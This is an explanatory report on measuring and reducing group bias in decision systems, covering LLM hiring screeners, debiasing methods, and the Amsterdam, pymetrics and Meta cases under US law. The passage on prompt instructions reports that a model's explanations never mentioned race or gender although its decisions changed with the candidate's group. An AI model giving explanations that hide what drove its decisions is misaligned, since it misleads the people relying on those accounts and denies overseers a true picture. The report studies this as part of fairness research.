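Developers of hiring tools often defend equal selection rates by citing the US four-fifths rule, which checks whether a group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* argues that the rule is not a legal standard for establishing discrimination, and that it flags some practices that need no further scrutiny and misses others that do.

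Corbett-Davies and Goel think that equalizing error rates is the wrong goal. They would estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible, using protected attributes where these improve the estimates, and usually apply one threshold to everyone. In the COMPAS data, women with a score of 7 reoffended less than 50% of the time and men with the same score more than 60%, so ignoring sex overstates women's risk. They would set the threshold by weighing the benefits and harms of the decision. If the benefit of preventing a violent crime is four times the harm of detaining someone, courts should detain people whose risk exceeds 25%.

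Their main argument is that error rates depend on how risk is spread across a whole group, while discrimination concerns the standard each person has to meet. The lender's baseline applies the same 50% cut-off to accurate scores in both groups, yet its false positive rates are 30% and 5.7%. Economists call this problem infra-marginality, because the error rates include people far from the margin where the decision could go either way.

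A false positive rate can even fall when a group's situation gets worse. Suppose a group has 100 defendants who would not reoffend, and a court detains 30 of them. Police then start arresting members of the group for minor drug offences. This adds 100 defendants who would not reoffend, and the court releases them all. The group's false positive rate falls from 30% to 15%, although nobody in it is better off.

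Hardt and colleagues argued that requiring equal error rates encourages decision-makers to collect better data on the group with more errors. Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that worse data can also equalize the rates. In the COMPAS data, they made the risk estimates for Black defendants less informative until the false positive rates matched. This reduced the chance of ranking a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender from 76% to 57%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The published version of their paper, *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023), also argues that common fairness criteria typically lead to policies that another available policy would beat on every goal at stake.

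Chouldechova's analysis is a good reply because it ties error rates to harm. Suppose a court gives high-risk defendants 12 months and low-risk defendants 2. If the false positive rate is 40% in one group and 20% in another, people who would never reoffend serve on average 10 × 0.2 = 2 months longer in the first group. The spread of risk explains the difference, but those people still serve the extra time. A court therefore can't dismiss the gap as a statistical curiosity, and it has a reason to make the penalty for a high score less severe. This doesn't show that courts should equalize the rates, since the two-threshold rule also detains lower-risk people in place of higher-risk ones.

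A single threshold is also only as fair as the estimates it uses. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that arrest records can overstate Black defendants' risk and that there is no easy solution. They suggest predicting arrests for violent crime, which researchers believe are less distorted. Even calibrated estimates cause problems when they are less informative for some groups. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) points out that groups whose outcomes are harder to predict get fewer extreme scores, so a programme that selects the highest scores will tend to pass them over. If poor records gave everybody in a group a score of 30%, a lender with a 50% cut-off would refuse the whole group, including people whom better records would show to be safe borrowers.

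These replies support improving labels, features and penalties more than they support training for equal error rates regardless of why the rates differ. Equalizing error rates is easier to defend when there is evidence that bad records caused the difference, as in the cases Blum and Stangl studied.

Another criticism of all the criteria that compare rates is that they miss differences in people's circumstances. *Measuring justice in machine learning* (2020) draws on philosophers who judge justice by what people are able to do and be. Approval rates are easy for the public to check, but they don't show that a refused loan may be an inconvenience for someone with savings and cause someone else to lose their home.

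*Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (2022) proves that fairness criteria based on the benefit to people can also be incompatible with each other if they scale the benefits differently. Suppose the best possible lending policy would raise yearly income by $1,000 per person in group A and $2,000 in group B. A lender that raises income by $500 in both groups achieves half of the possible gain in A but only a quarter in B. To achieve half in both, it would have to raise income by $500 in A and $1,000 in B.

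## Debiasing language models that screen or score people

An employer can give a large language model a job advertisement and a résumé and ask it whether to interview the applicant. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). Developers pretrain it on a huge amount of text, then post-train it on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own answers.

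The input has no column for the group, but a name, a pronoun or a former college can signal it. The employer can't reweight the pretraining data, so it has to train the model further or use it as it is. The decision is also a piece of text. If the model must answer yes or no, an engineer who can see its probabilities can still compute a score:

score = log P(yes) − log P(no)

A penalty can act on this score as on any other. Written assessments are harder to penalize, because two of them can make the same recommendation in different tones. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) looks for such differences in tone in résumé summaries by asking for three factual sentences and one that judges how well the applicant fits the job.

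### Paired-name tests

The usual test comes from experiments in which economists sent employers matching résumés under different names. The tester gives the model each résumé twice, changes only the name, and compares the interview rates. If the model selects 300 of 1,000 résumés for interview with one set of names and 270 with the other, the paired gap is 3 percentage points. The gap can be zero even if changing the name changes the decision for 120 résumés, as long as 60 of those changes favor each set of names. A model can also answer the same prompt differently on different runs, so *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) compares name effects with the variation between repeated runs.

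In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) ran a similar test on 29 models across 177 US occupations, but stated each candidate's group outright. The table compares the 20 post-trained models with human employers in earlier experiments.

| Comparison between equally qualified candidates | Human employers | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
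| Women, relative to men | 4% more positive responses | 13% more |
| Black candidates, relative to white | 32% fewer | 9% more |
| Disabled candidates, relative to non-disabled | 41% fewer | 6% fewer |

They also compared ten models before and after post-training. The advantages for women and Black candidates grew about fivefold, and the disability penalty grew about 2.5 times. But the weight on qualifications also grew 3.4 to 4.5 times, because the pretrained models hardly responded to anything in the profile. Relative to qualifications, the disability penalty shrank, while the other two effects grew slightly. The result still matters for debiasing, because outsiders can repeat post-training on any model whose parameters are public.

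### Fine-tuning on pairs

The simplest method changes the data and keeps the ordinary loss. For every training record, the engineer adds a copy with the group signal switched and the label unchanged. If the signal is sex, each profile then appears equally often as a man and as a woman with the same label, so the stated sex no longer helps predict the label.

Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Intrinsic Meets Extrinsic Fairness* with three small open models, Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and Phi-3. They turned rows of census and credit data into sentences such as "sex is male" and fine-tuned the models to answer yes or no. On the Adult census data, the gap in selection rates fell from 34.2 points to 30.9 for Phi-3 but stayed at 30.8 for Llama and 31.3 for Gemma. On employment data, where the gaps were already below 8 points, none fell by more than half a point.

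A model that learns to ignore the word that states a person's sex is much like one trained without that word, so it can still use proxies for sex such as occupation and working hours.

Arzaghi and colleagues also used a penalty to weaken stereotypes before fine-tuning. They asked the models questions such as who is wealthy, and penalized

(P(stereotyped answer) − P(opposite answer))²

Other loss terms lowered the probability of the stereotyped answer, raised that of the opposite answer, and kept the model's general behaviour close to the original. In Llama, the difference between the two probabilities on poverty questions fell from 56 points to 6, but the selection gap on Adult fell only from 30.8 points to 30.3. Removing a stereotype from a model's answers may therefore do little to reduce bias in its decisions.

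The best result came when Llama only turned each record into numbers and a logistic regression made the decision. On the employment data, the stereotype penalty and the switched copies together cut the selection gap from 8.4 points to 1.4, and accuracy rose from 74.7% to 76.6%. On the small German Credit data set, the same combination cut accuracy from 80.3% to 70.0%.

### Penalizing differences between paired answers

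An engineer can also penalize the difference between two answers directly. For yes-or-no decisions, this could be the squared difference between the paired scores, much like Singh's penalty for flipping the group attribute. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, extended the idea to free text. At every token, they compared the model's predictions under the two prompts:

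total loss = ordinary loss + λ × average difference between next-token predictions

Jensen–Shannon divergence measures the difference between the two sets of probabilities and is zero when they match. They built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differed only in race (Black or white) or gender (female or male). They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on the 1,737 pairs in which race or gender should not matter, such as requests for cooking instructions.

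The penalty worked well on multiple-choice tests but much less well on open answers. When asked how to save money, one model gave a white user general advice and referred a Black user to Black-led institutions and churches. The two answers began similarly but became more different as they went on. The penalty also discourages harmless differences, such as writing "he" in one answer and "she" in the other.

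### Rewarding equal treatment

Reinforcement training scores whole answers instead. Demir and colleagues used a version called GRPO, in which the model writes 16 answers to a prompt, a separate reward model scores them, and training makes the above-average answers more likely. The procedure doesn't compare the answers given to different groups. In their experiment, ordinary GRPO made answers more helpful but widened the gap between groups in yes-or-no decisions.

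The reward model was part of the cause. It scored an identical answer about 0.24 points higher on average when the prompt named a white or male person. A constant bonus would cancel out, because GRPO compares answers only within one prompt. But the bonus depended on the answer. Answers written for a white user gained 0.33 points under the white prompt, while those written for a Black user gained only 0.15. The reward model therefore favoured answers tailored to the group, and training taught the language model to tailor them.

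Demir and colleagues' remedy adds a penalty on the difference between the two prompts' average rewards, μ and μ′:

½(μ − μ′)²

Each answer's reward changes by α times the gap between the two prompts' average rewards times the answer's distance from the average of the other answers to its prompt. Suppose the averages are 6 and 4 and α is 0.1. An answer that scores 1 point above average loses 0.2 points on the first prompt and gains 0.2 on the second. Training therefore pushes scores down for the better-served group and up for the other, so it could narrow the gap by making the better-served group's answers worse. In the experiment, general answer quality stayed close to that of ordinary GRPO.

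The most successful version compares both sets of answers under the same prompt, after simple rules have swapped words such as "she" and "he". This removes any constant bonus for one group. Three other language models, acting as judges, gave it the highest ratings for equal treatment. But the gap in yes-or-no decisions still widened under every method, only more slowly. When the training also included prompts where the group does matter, that gap ended as wide as with ordinary GRPO. The evidence is therefore weakest for yes-or-no decisions, which are the part of the test closest to hiring.

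Preference training needs no separate reward model. Its data are prompts with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. The standard objective, direct preference optimization (DPO), which *BiasGuard* (2025) sets out, is

loss = −log σ(β log[π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − β log[π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)])

Here π is the probability that the model now gives an answer, π₀ is that probability before training, σ is the logistic function, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes from the original model. Before training, the loss is 0.693. If β is 0.1, doubling the preferred answer's probability and halving the other answer's lowers the loss to 0.626.

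Preference training can reward equal treatment by using the answer a model gives without the group signal as the preferred answer. According to Demir and colleagues, *Mitigating LLM biases toward spurious social contexts using direct preference optimization* (Nam and Demszky, 2026) uses the model's own reasoning on a prompt without that signal. This only helps if the model behaves well on that prompt.

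Reducing a language model's bias on one attribute can change its bias on others, as it can in conventional models. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) used DPO to reduce gender bias in three open models, then checked nine attributes and found noticeable spillover. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) intervenes earlier by training the reward model to rank answers correctly at the same rate for every group.

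### Instructions in the prompt

The easiest alternative to training is to tell the model not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested four such instructions on real résumés with changed names. In simple prompts, the gaps between groups were close to zero. They then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page to the prompts.

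With Meta's details, the gap in interview rates between Black and white candidates rose to between 6 and 9 points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In Mistral Small, an open model, it rose from 2 points to 11. Every gap favoured Black and female candidates. Deleting the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's group, and none of the model's explanations mentioned race or gender. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) found in *Small Changes, Big Impact* that asking for explanations may even amplify bias. An employer that wants to rely on an instruction therefore has to test it in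 the exact prompt the employer will use, and again after every change to that prompt.

### Editing the model's internal activations

Karvonen and Marks also changed the models' internal values, or activations, while the models were running. They gave each model invented cases that differed by race or gender and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between the two averages, after rescaling, gives a direction u that tracks the group. For each activation v, the edit is

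v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

where v·u measures how far v lies along that direction and b is the midpoint between the two groups. If the group averages lie at 4 and 2, then b is 3, and the edit moves every applicant to 3 and leaves everything at right angles to u unchanged. The method applies this at every layer and every token.

The edit cut the gaps to below 2.5 points in all four open models, and usually below 1, even with the same company details that had made the instructions ineffective. It also worked when the résumé signalled race only through membership of a college's alumni group. That test compared Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, with Georgetown and Emory. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by 0.1 to 1.1 points in three models and by 3.7 in the fourth.

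This is the strongest evidence that any of these methods still works when prompts include realistic details, but the prompts still lacked full job descriptions. The edit also requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial model usually don't have. Training might work equally well with realistic prompts, but the experiments of Arzaghi and colleagues and of Demir and colleagues don't show that it does. Demir and colleagues measured yes-or-no decisions on short scenarios from the same source as one of the simple tests in which instructions alone had seemed to work.

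### Eight conventional methods against eight prompting methods

Many decisions about people are based on tables of records, which an employer or lender could analyze with either a language model or a conventional one. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) compared the two on six tasks from Adult, COMPAS and a credit card default data set. The eight conventional debiasing methods, each applied to four types of model, included adversarial training, MirrorFair and an adjustment for equalized odds.

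The eight language-model methods gave GPT-4o-mini 16 labelled examples in the prompt and differed in how they chose them. Some balanced the groups, some used only examples from the disadvantaged group, one switched labels, and three searched for the best set with a genetic algorithm. Li and colleagues later fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B on all the training records, with and without conventional corrections to the data. The table gives average accuracy, then the average gap in selection rates in percentage points.

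| Task | Conventional methods | Examples in the prompt | Fine-tuned language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 83.4%, 10.8 | 78.5%, 15.4 | 85.1%, 13.7 |
| COMPAS, sex | 64.4%, 12.7 | 61.4%, 13.1 | 65.1%, 10.5 |
| COMPAS, race | 64.0%, 11.6 | 59.0%, 38.9 | 64.1%, 18.5 |
| Credit card default, sex | 81.0%, 1.2 | 66.9%, 3.7 | 81.3%, 1.0 |

Across all six tasks, the conventional methods left selection gaps 48.3% smaller than prompting did and were 11.1% more accurate. They were significantly better in 13 of 18 fairness comparisons and 20 of 24 comparisons of predictive quality. On the Adult dataset, they were also significantly better in 46 of 56 comparisons with stronger models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-v3.2 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking).

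Earlier papers had reported better results for prompting, and Li and colleagues attributed much of the difference to test sets with equal numbers of every group and label. On Adult, with sex as the attribute, the average selection gap was 7.4 points on a balanced test set and 16.2 on a random sample. Balancing a test set can shrink the gap without changing any of the model's decisions. With equal numbers of repayers and defaulters in each group, the invented lender's baseline would approve 55% of group A and 29.5% of group B, a gap of 25.5 points instead of 40.

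Fine-tuning on all the records removed most of the disadvantage, but it was not significantly fairer than the conventional methods in any of the 18 comparisons. It also took an average of 1.1 hours and cost an average of $8.32 per task and strategy. Li and colleagues conclude that language models are not a general solution, because neither stronger models nor fuller training gave a consistent advantage over cheaper methods.

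That conclusion is sound for tables, though the study compares the average method of each kind, not the best. It doesn't cover résumés, which a conventional model can't read without help. An employer could do as Arzaghi and colleagues did and use a language model to turn text into numbers, then a conventional model with conventional debiasing to decide.

### Equal treatment of names and equal outcomes for applicants

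A paired test changes only the name, but real applicants from different groups also differ in schooling, work history and wording. The lender's district model would pass a paired-name test, just as it passes Singh's test, despite its large gap in approvals. A model could also fail the test and still have equal selection rates, if its preference for some names offset other differences between the groups.

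Removing names from résumés isn't enough to prevent bias either. Tan and colleagues took 100 résumés without names and added languages, hobbies, volunteering and other activities associated with four ethnic groups and two genders in Singapore. These details could materially change the hiring outcome. *Beyond the Name* (2026) builds a stricter test from 620 Australian résumés by giving every candidate the same language skills, so only other cues can reveal their group.

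Real applications can produce very different results from tests with paired names. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), a study by the hiring-software company Eightfold, used about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs. According to Papernotes, the general language models had racial impact ratios of 0.809 or less, meaning the least-selected group's selection rate was at most about 81% of the most-selected group's. Eightfold's specialized model reached 0.957 and ranked candidates better, with an AUC of 0.85 against 0.77. Eightfold has a commercial interest in that comparison. Low ratios among real applicants are compatible with paired tests that favour Black candidates, because the two measure different things.

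Equal treatment may also be the wrong target for some groups. Wang and colleagues point out that US disability law requires reasonable accommodation as well as identical treatment. They also found that post-training made models penalize missing work experience more heavily for disabled candidates than for others. A paired test that used only complete résumés would miss this difference.

A paired test also does not show whether the model picks people who would do the job well. To compare true positive rates, an employer would need to know how each applicant would have performed, but it can observe performance only for the people it hires.

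## Debiased models in use, and the law on group data

Three organizations that tried to reduce group bias in a working system have left unusually full records. The city of Amsterdam reweighted the training data of a model that checked welfare applications. The US hiring-software company pymetrics tested its trained models for bias and deployed only those that passed. Meta added software that adjusts who sees a housing ad while it is running.

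### Amsterdam's welfare check

Amsterdam's model, Smart Check, flagged welfare applications for closer review. Caseworkers had done this themselves, sending about 7% of cases to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon people to meetings and visit their homes. The city wanted fewer investigations, a larger share of them justified, and no bias against vulnerable groups. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reconstructs the project from the city's code, documents and results.

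The model used 15 features, including ones on income, assets, housing and past benefits. None of them recorded an applicant's sex, nationality or ethnicity. The model flagged everyone who scored above 0.56. The training records came from past investigations, and the city admitted that their labels depended on subjective judgement.

Whether the first model was biased, and against whom, depended on the measure.

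| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures, but flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong. The city chose to equalize the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

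That measure is looser than equal false positive rates, which are calculated only among people whose applications were in order. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these records were worth investigating. If the city had cut the share of non-Dutch applicants wrongly flagged to 13.7%, a non-Dutch applicant whose application was in order would have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch applicant.

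The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people of non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people of Western nationality. Overall, it was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were. The caseworkers wrongly investigated women more often than men, and non-Dutch applicants apparently less often than Dutch ones.

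The city then reweighted the training records by nationality. Among cases worth investigating, it gave non-Western applicants less weight and Western applicants more, and it did the reverse among the other cases. The Kamiran–Calders method adjusts weights in the same directions. Because nationality was not an input to the model, the weights could only change how the model used features that partly reveal nationality.

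In testing, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants in the share of wrong flags nearly vanished, but the gap in how often a flag was wrong grew substantially. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and the city's reweighting, which corrected only for nationality, widened the difference.

### The reversal in the pilot

In 2023 the city used the reweighted model on all incoming applications for about three months. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, while the city's *Researchworthiness* page in the Dutch Algorithm Register gives April to July. An employee checked each flag before a full investigation, and another made the final decision on the benefit.

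The bias was now reversed. The model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The number of investigations rose, and they were hardly more likely to find a problem than the caseworkers' had been. In late November 2023 the city announced that it would shelve the system. The Algorithm Register lists it as out of use, although the entry still describes more equal treatment as one of its advantages.

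The model probably flagged too many people because more than half of its training records were labelled worth investigating, a far higher share than among ordinary applicants, which made its scores too high. If the true share was 50% in the training records and 7% in the pilot, and nothing else differed, a score of 56% would correspond to a real chance of about 9%. Lighthouse Reports notes that the city could easily have fixed this by raising the cut-off.

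A low cut-off does not by itself explain why the bias changed direction, and Lighthouse Reports does not answer that question. Chance may be part of the reason. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 10% of 1,000 men and 12.2% of 1,000 women, which is also a 22% difference. The gap would be 2.2 percentage points, give or take 2.8, so the true gap could be zero.

The people judging the flags may also have affected the results. In the earlier test, experts re-examined cases without consequences for anyone, while in the pilot, staff judged live applications. Both gaps that reversed in the pilot ran in the same direction as the caseworkers' old ones. That could reflect a difference in how staff judged cases, a change in who applied, or weights that overcorrected on new data.

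The model replaced the caseworkers' screening entirely, so the city had no caseworker figures from the same months to compare with the model's. If the pilot had sent a random half of the applications to caseworkers, it would have shown whether they produced the same gaps.

The evidence has limits too. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran Lighthouse Reports' tests itself and returned totals. The city could not reproduce its original split between training and test data, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed somewhat from those in its own bias report. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers, and the main pattern was the same in both sets of figures.

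### How pymetrics used group data

Applicants to a pymetrics client play online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks. A model then recommends those who play like the client's successful employees. Pymetrics tested its models against the four-fifths rule, from the 1978 federal guidelines on employee selection. Under this rule, a group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, and a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact. For the invented lender's baseline model, the ratio is 20/60 = 0.33.

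In 2020 a team from Northeastern University examined the company's source code. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, describe the process as follows:

1. Between 50 and 100 of the client's high-performing employees play the games. The company draws a comparison group from its database of past players.
2. A support vector machine, a model that looks for the widest margin between two classes, learns to tell the two groups apart. It receives no information about sex or race.
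3. The company applies the trained model to a separate set of typically more than 10,000 players who have stated their sex and race, and calculates the impact ratios.
4. It searches for the set of game features that gives the best predictions with the least bias. If no model meets its standards for both, it works with the client to choose better example employees, or deploys nothing.

Published descriptions of this process appear to conflict. *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* (Wilson, Mislove and colleagues) states that the company used group data only in "post-training" tests. A later study, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), cites the same audit as finding that the models were constrained to avoid adverse impact "during training".

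The difference comes from what each calls training. Group data played no part in training if the word means fitting one model's parameters, but it did if the word covers the whole search for a model, because it helped decide which features the final model used. The method is therefore a form of model selection. It has no penalty in the loss and no weights based on group, but it can still reject a more accurate model because of its effect on a group. The company's choice also had a practical reason, since employers may be unwilling to reveal the sex and race of the employees whose data train the model.

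The audit found that the code did what the company said. The researchers tried to get a biased model through by manipulating the employees' data but failed each time. The code did not stop a data scientist from uploading an untested model, so the company relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist.

The company funded the audit through a grant to the university, which it paid in full before seeing the findings, and its staff co-authored the published paper. The researchers had agreed not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule and not to test combined groups such as Black women. They did not examine whether the games predict job performance, and they could not directly check whether the players in the test set resembled the people who would apply for a given job.

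### Passing overall and failing job by job

Bommasani and colleagues later obtained the company's records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The rate for Black applicants is 0.90 times the rate for white applicants, so the pooled figures pass the four-fifths rule.

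Pooling results across jobs can hide gaps that favor different groups. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each of two jobs. The model recommends 40 Black and 60 white applicants for the first job, and 60 Black and 40 white applicants for the second. Overall, it recommends half of each group, but the impact ratio for each job is 0.67. US guidelines apply the adverse impact test to each job separately, so Bommasani and colleagues did the same. They counted adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant.

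| Group | Positions tested | With adverse impact | After correction for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Asian | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| White | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% |

The correction matters because hundreds of separate tests will produce some false alarms. The study used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sets a stricter standard so that on average no more than 5% of the positions it flags are false alarms. It flags 82 positions for Black applicants, of which about four would be false alarms at that rate. The uncorrected 17.6% still has some legal relevance because a regulator can investigate a single position without testing hundreds of others.

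The 82 positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. If the models had recommended Black applicants for those jobs at the rate of the most selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have passed. A larger share of Black women's applications, about 44%, went to positions with adverse impact against Black women, a combination of race and gender that the 2020 audit left out.

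The two studies can both be right. The audit checked models before deployment, on a test set drawn from past players, while the later study looked at actual applicants. Applicants for a particular job may play the games differently from the test set, and even a small difference can cause a model that barely passes at 0.82 to fail. The company said it retested models after deployment and replaced those that failed, but the audit did not cover that step. Some of the records also predate the audit.

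About 60% of applicants did not state their race, and the records do not show whom employers hired or who would have done the job well. Adverse impact can justify an investigation, but it does not prove that an employer broke the law, because the employer may be able to show that the selection method serves a business need.

### Meta's correction for housing ads

On June 21, 2022, the US government sued Meta, alleging that Facebook's system for choosing who sees housing ads discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics. Meta settled. According to the Justice Department's page on the case, the company paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Fair Housing Act at the time. It also agreed to build what became the Variance Reduction System.

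The system compares an ad's eligible audience, the active users who match the advertiser's criteria, with its actual audience, the users who see the ad. For each group, the system subtracts its share of the ad's views from its share of all ad views among the eligible audience. The variance is half the sum of the absolute differences. If men and women each account for half of the eligible audience's ad views, but the ad gets 40% of its views from men and 60% from women, the variance is ½(10% + 10%) = 10%.

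Facebook chooses ads by auction, using a machine-learning model to predict how likely each user is to respond. The Variance Reduction System adds a second model instead of retraining the first. The second model raises or lowers the advertiser's bid based on the latest variance and a numerical summary of the user. This resembles training under a limit, where the penalty for exceeding the limit changes during training, except that the correction happens while the ad runs. The second model doesn't receive individual users' race or sex. To measure the variance, Meta estimates race from surnames and postal areas and uses the sex that users report.

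The settlement required only a set share of housing ads to stay within a variance of 10%, and a lower share to stay within 5%. The table gives the final targets and the results for May to August 2024, from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

| Attribute and limit | Target, ads with at least 300 views | Result | Target, ads with over 1,000 views | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
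| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target, though about one in six ads with at least 300 views still exceeded the 10% limit for race. Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and paid with the government's consent, recalculated the results from totals that Meta supplied.

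Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, ran the first fully independent test. They bought 36 pairs of identical ads for products and services such as golf, insurance and university courses, and labelled one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which switched the system on. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. For sex, the variance was already below 5% without the system in 15 of 18 pairs.

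The researchers could not see Meta's figures for the eligible audience, so they estimated those figures from the average audience of the ads that the system had corrected. This makes the corrected ads look closer to the target than they may have been, and it would hide any error that affected all of them equally. The test is therefore better evidence that the system changes who sees an ad than that it reaches the right mix of people.

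On average, ads reached 9.8% fewer people with Meta's system on and cost 12% more per person reached. In four of six tests of a hair product ad that Facebook mostly showed to Black users and women, both groups being compared saw less of the ad. The settlement allows this levelling down because it sets no minimum for the number of people an ad reaches. Imana and colleagues also tried splitting an ad's budget, which reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system did.

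The settlement's measure has other gaps. It counts views, so an ad seen once by each of 100 men and 100 times by one woman would have equal numbers of male and female views. It also counts every ad above the minimum equally, whatever its size. In a sample of political ads, exempting the largest 19% would have exempted 79% of all views. There is no evidence that Meta did this, but the race target would have permitted it.

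Meta also applied the system to job and credit ads, which the settlement did not require, but it seems to have had less effect on them. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair product ad as a housing ad, 43% to 44% of its audience was Black. With a job or credit label, the share was 55% to 60%, close to the 60% to 65% without the system.

*Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) described the system as still covering housing, job and credit ads in July 2025. But when the Justice Department announced the targets in 2023, it said court oversight would run through June 27, 2026. Unless the court extended that period, Meta can now choose whether to keep the system.

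### Group data in training and in decisions under US law

US employment law recognizes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means using a rule that looks neutral but selects groups at substantially different rates without adequate justification. Wilson and colleagues note that developers usually try to avoid disparate treatment by keeping protected attributes out of a model's inputs.

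Group-specific thresholds conflict with the ban on disparate treatment. In hiring, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act has explicitly forbidden employers since 1991 to adjust employment test scores, or to use different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

A model that used group data only in training applies the same rule to every applicant, so the ban does not clearly cover it. The Supreme Court's 2009 decision in *Ricci v. DeStefano* points to a similar distinction. New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than minority candidates. The Court ruled that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. But it also said that, before giving a test, employers may consider how to design it to be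 fair to people of every race.

Choosing a model before anyone applies looks more like designing a test than discarding its results. This supports pymetrics' method, and perhaps reweighting and penalties too. The argument is weaker when training deliberately shifts decisions in one group's favour. Lipton and colleagues argued that such a model may treat groups differently through proxies even if it isn't given anyone's group, and a court could agree.

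Legal risk can also limit how far a company goes to reduce bias. Wilson and colleagues report that choosing a less accurate model to meet a standard that regulators do not recognize, such as equal rates for combinations of race and sex, could create grounds for a legal dispute. This was one reason they left such combinations out of the audit.

The distinction between training and decisions is useful only to organizations that have group data. US rules generally stop lenders from asking about race or sex for consumer loans other than mortgages, so a lender would have to estimate the groups of past applicants for these loans from names and addresses before using most methods that change training.

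### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2024, nine federal agencies said that existing civil rights law applied to automated systems. The Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024) warned that data correlated with protected groups could lead to discriminatory outcomes. It also pointed employers to guidance on how hiring software can cause disparate impact.

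Federal policy changed in April 2025, when President Trump issued Executive Order 14281. He aimed to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and told agencies to give low priority to enforcing such liability. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, moved to close its pending disparate-impact cases by the end of September. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability from its civil rights rules for organizations that receive its funding.

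An executive order cannot repeal a statute, and Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so rejected applicants can still sue for disparate impact without the government's help. In 2026, Bommasani and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how the order would affect future employment policy.

Since the retreat, an employer that ignores a gap in selection rates has less to fear from federal regulators, while one that uses race to reduce the gap can still face a claim of disparate treatment. Testing a model is probably the safest use of group data, because testing alone does not change any decisions. Acting on the results is riskier, but ignoring them leaves the employer open to private claims.

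New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, but its guidance appears to let a vendor combine data from several employers. Pooled data can hide the kind of adverse impact that Bommasani and colleagues found. Employers also have discretion over whether the law applies to them, which has limited its effect.

### What EU law allows

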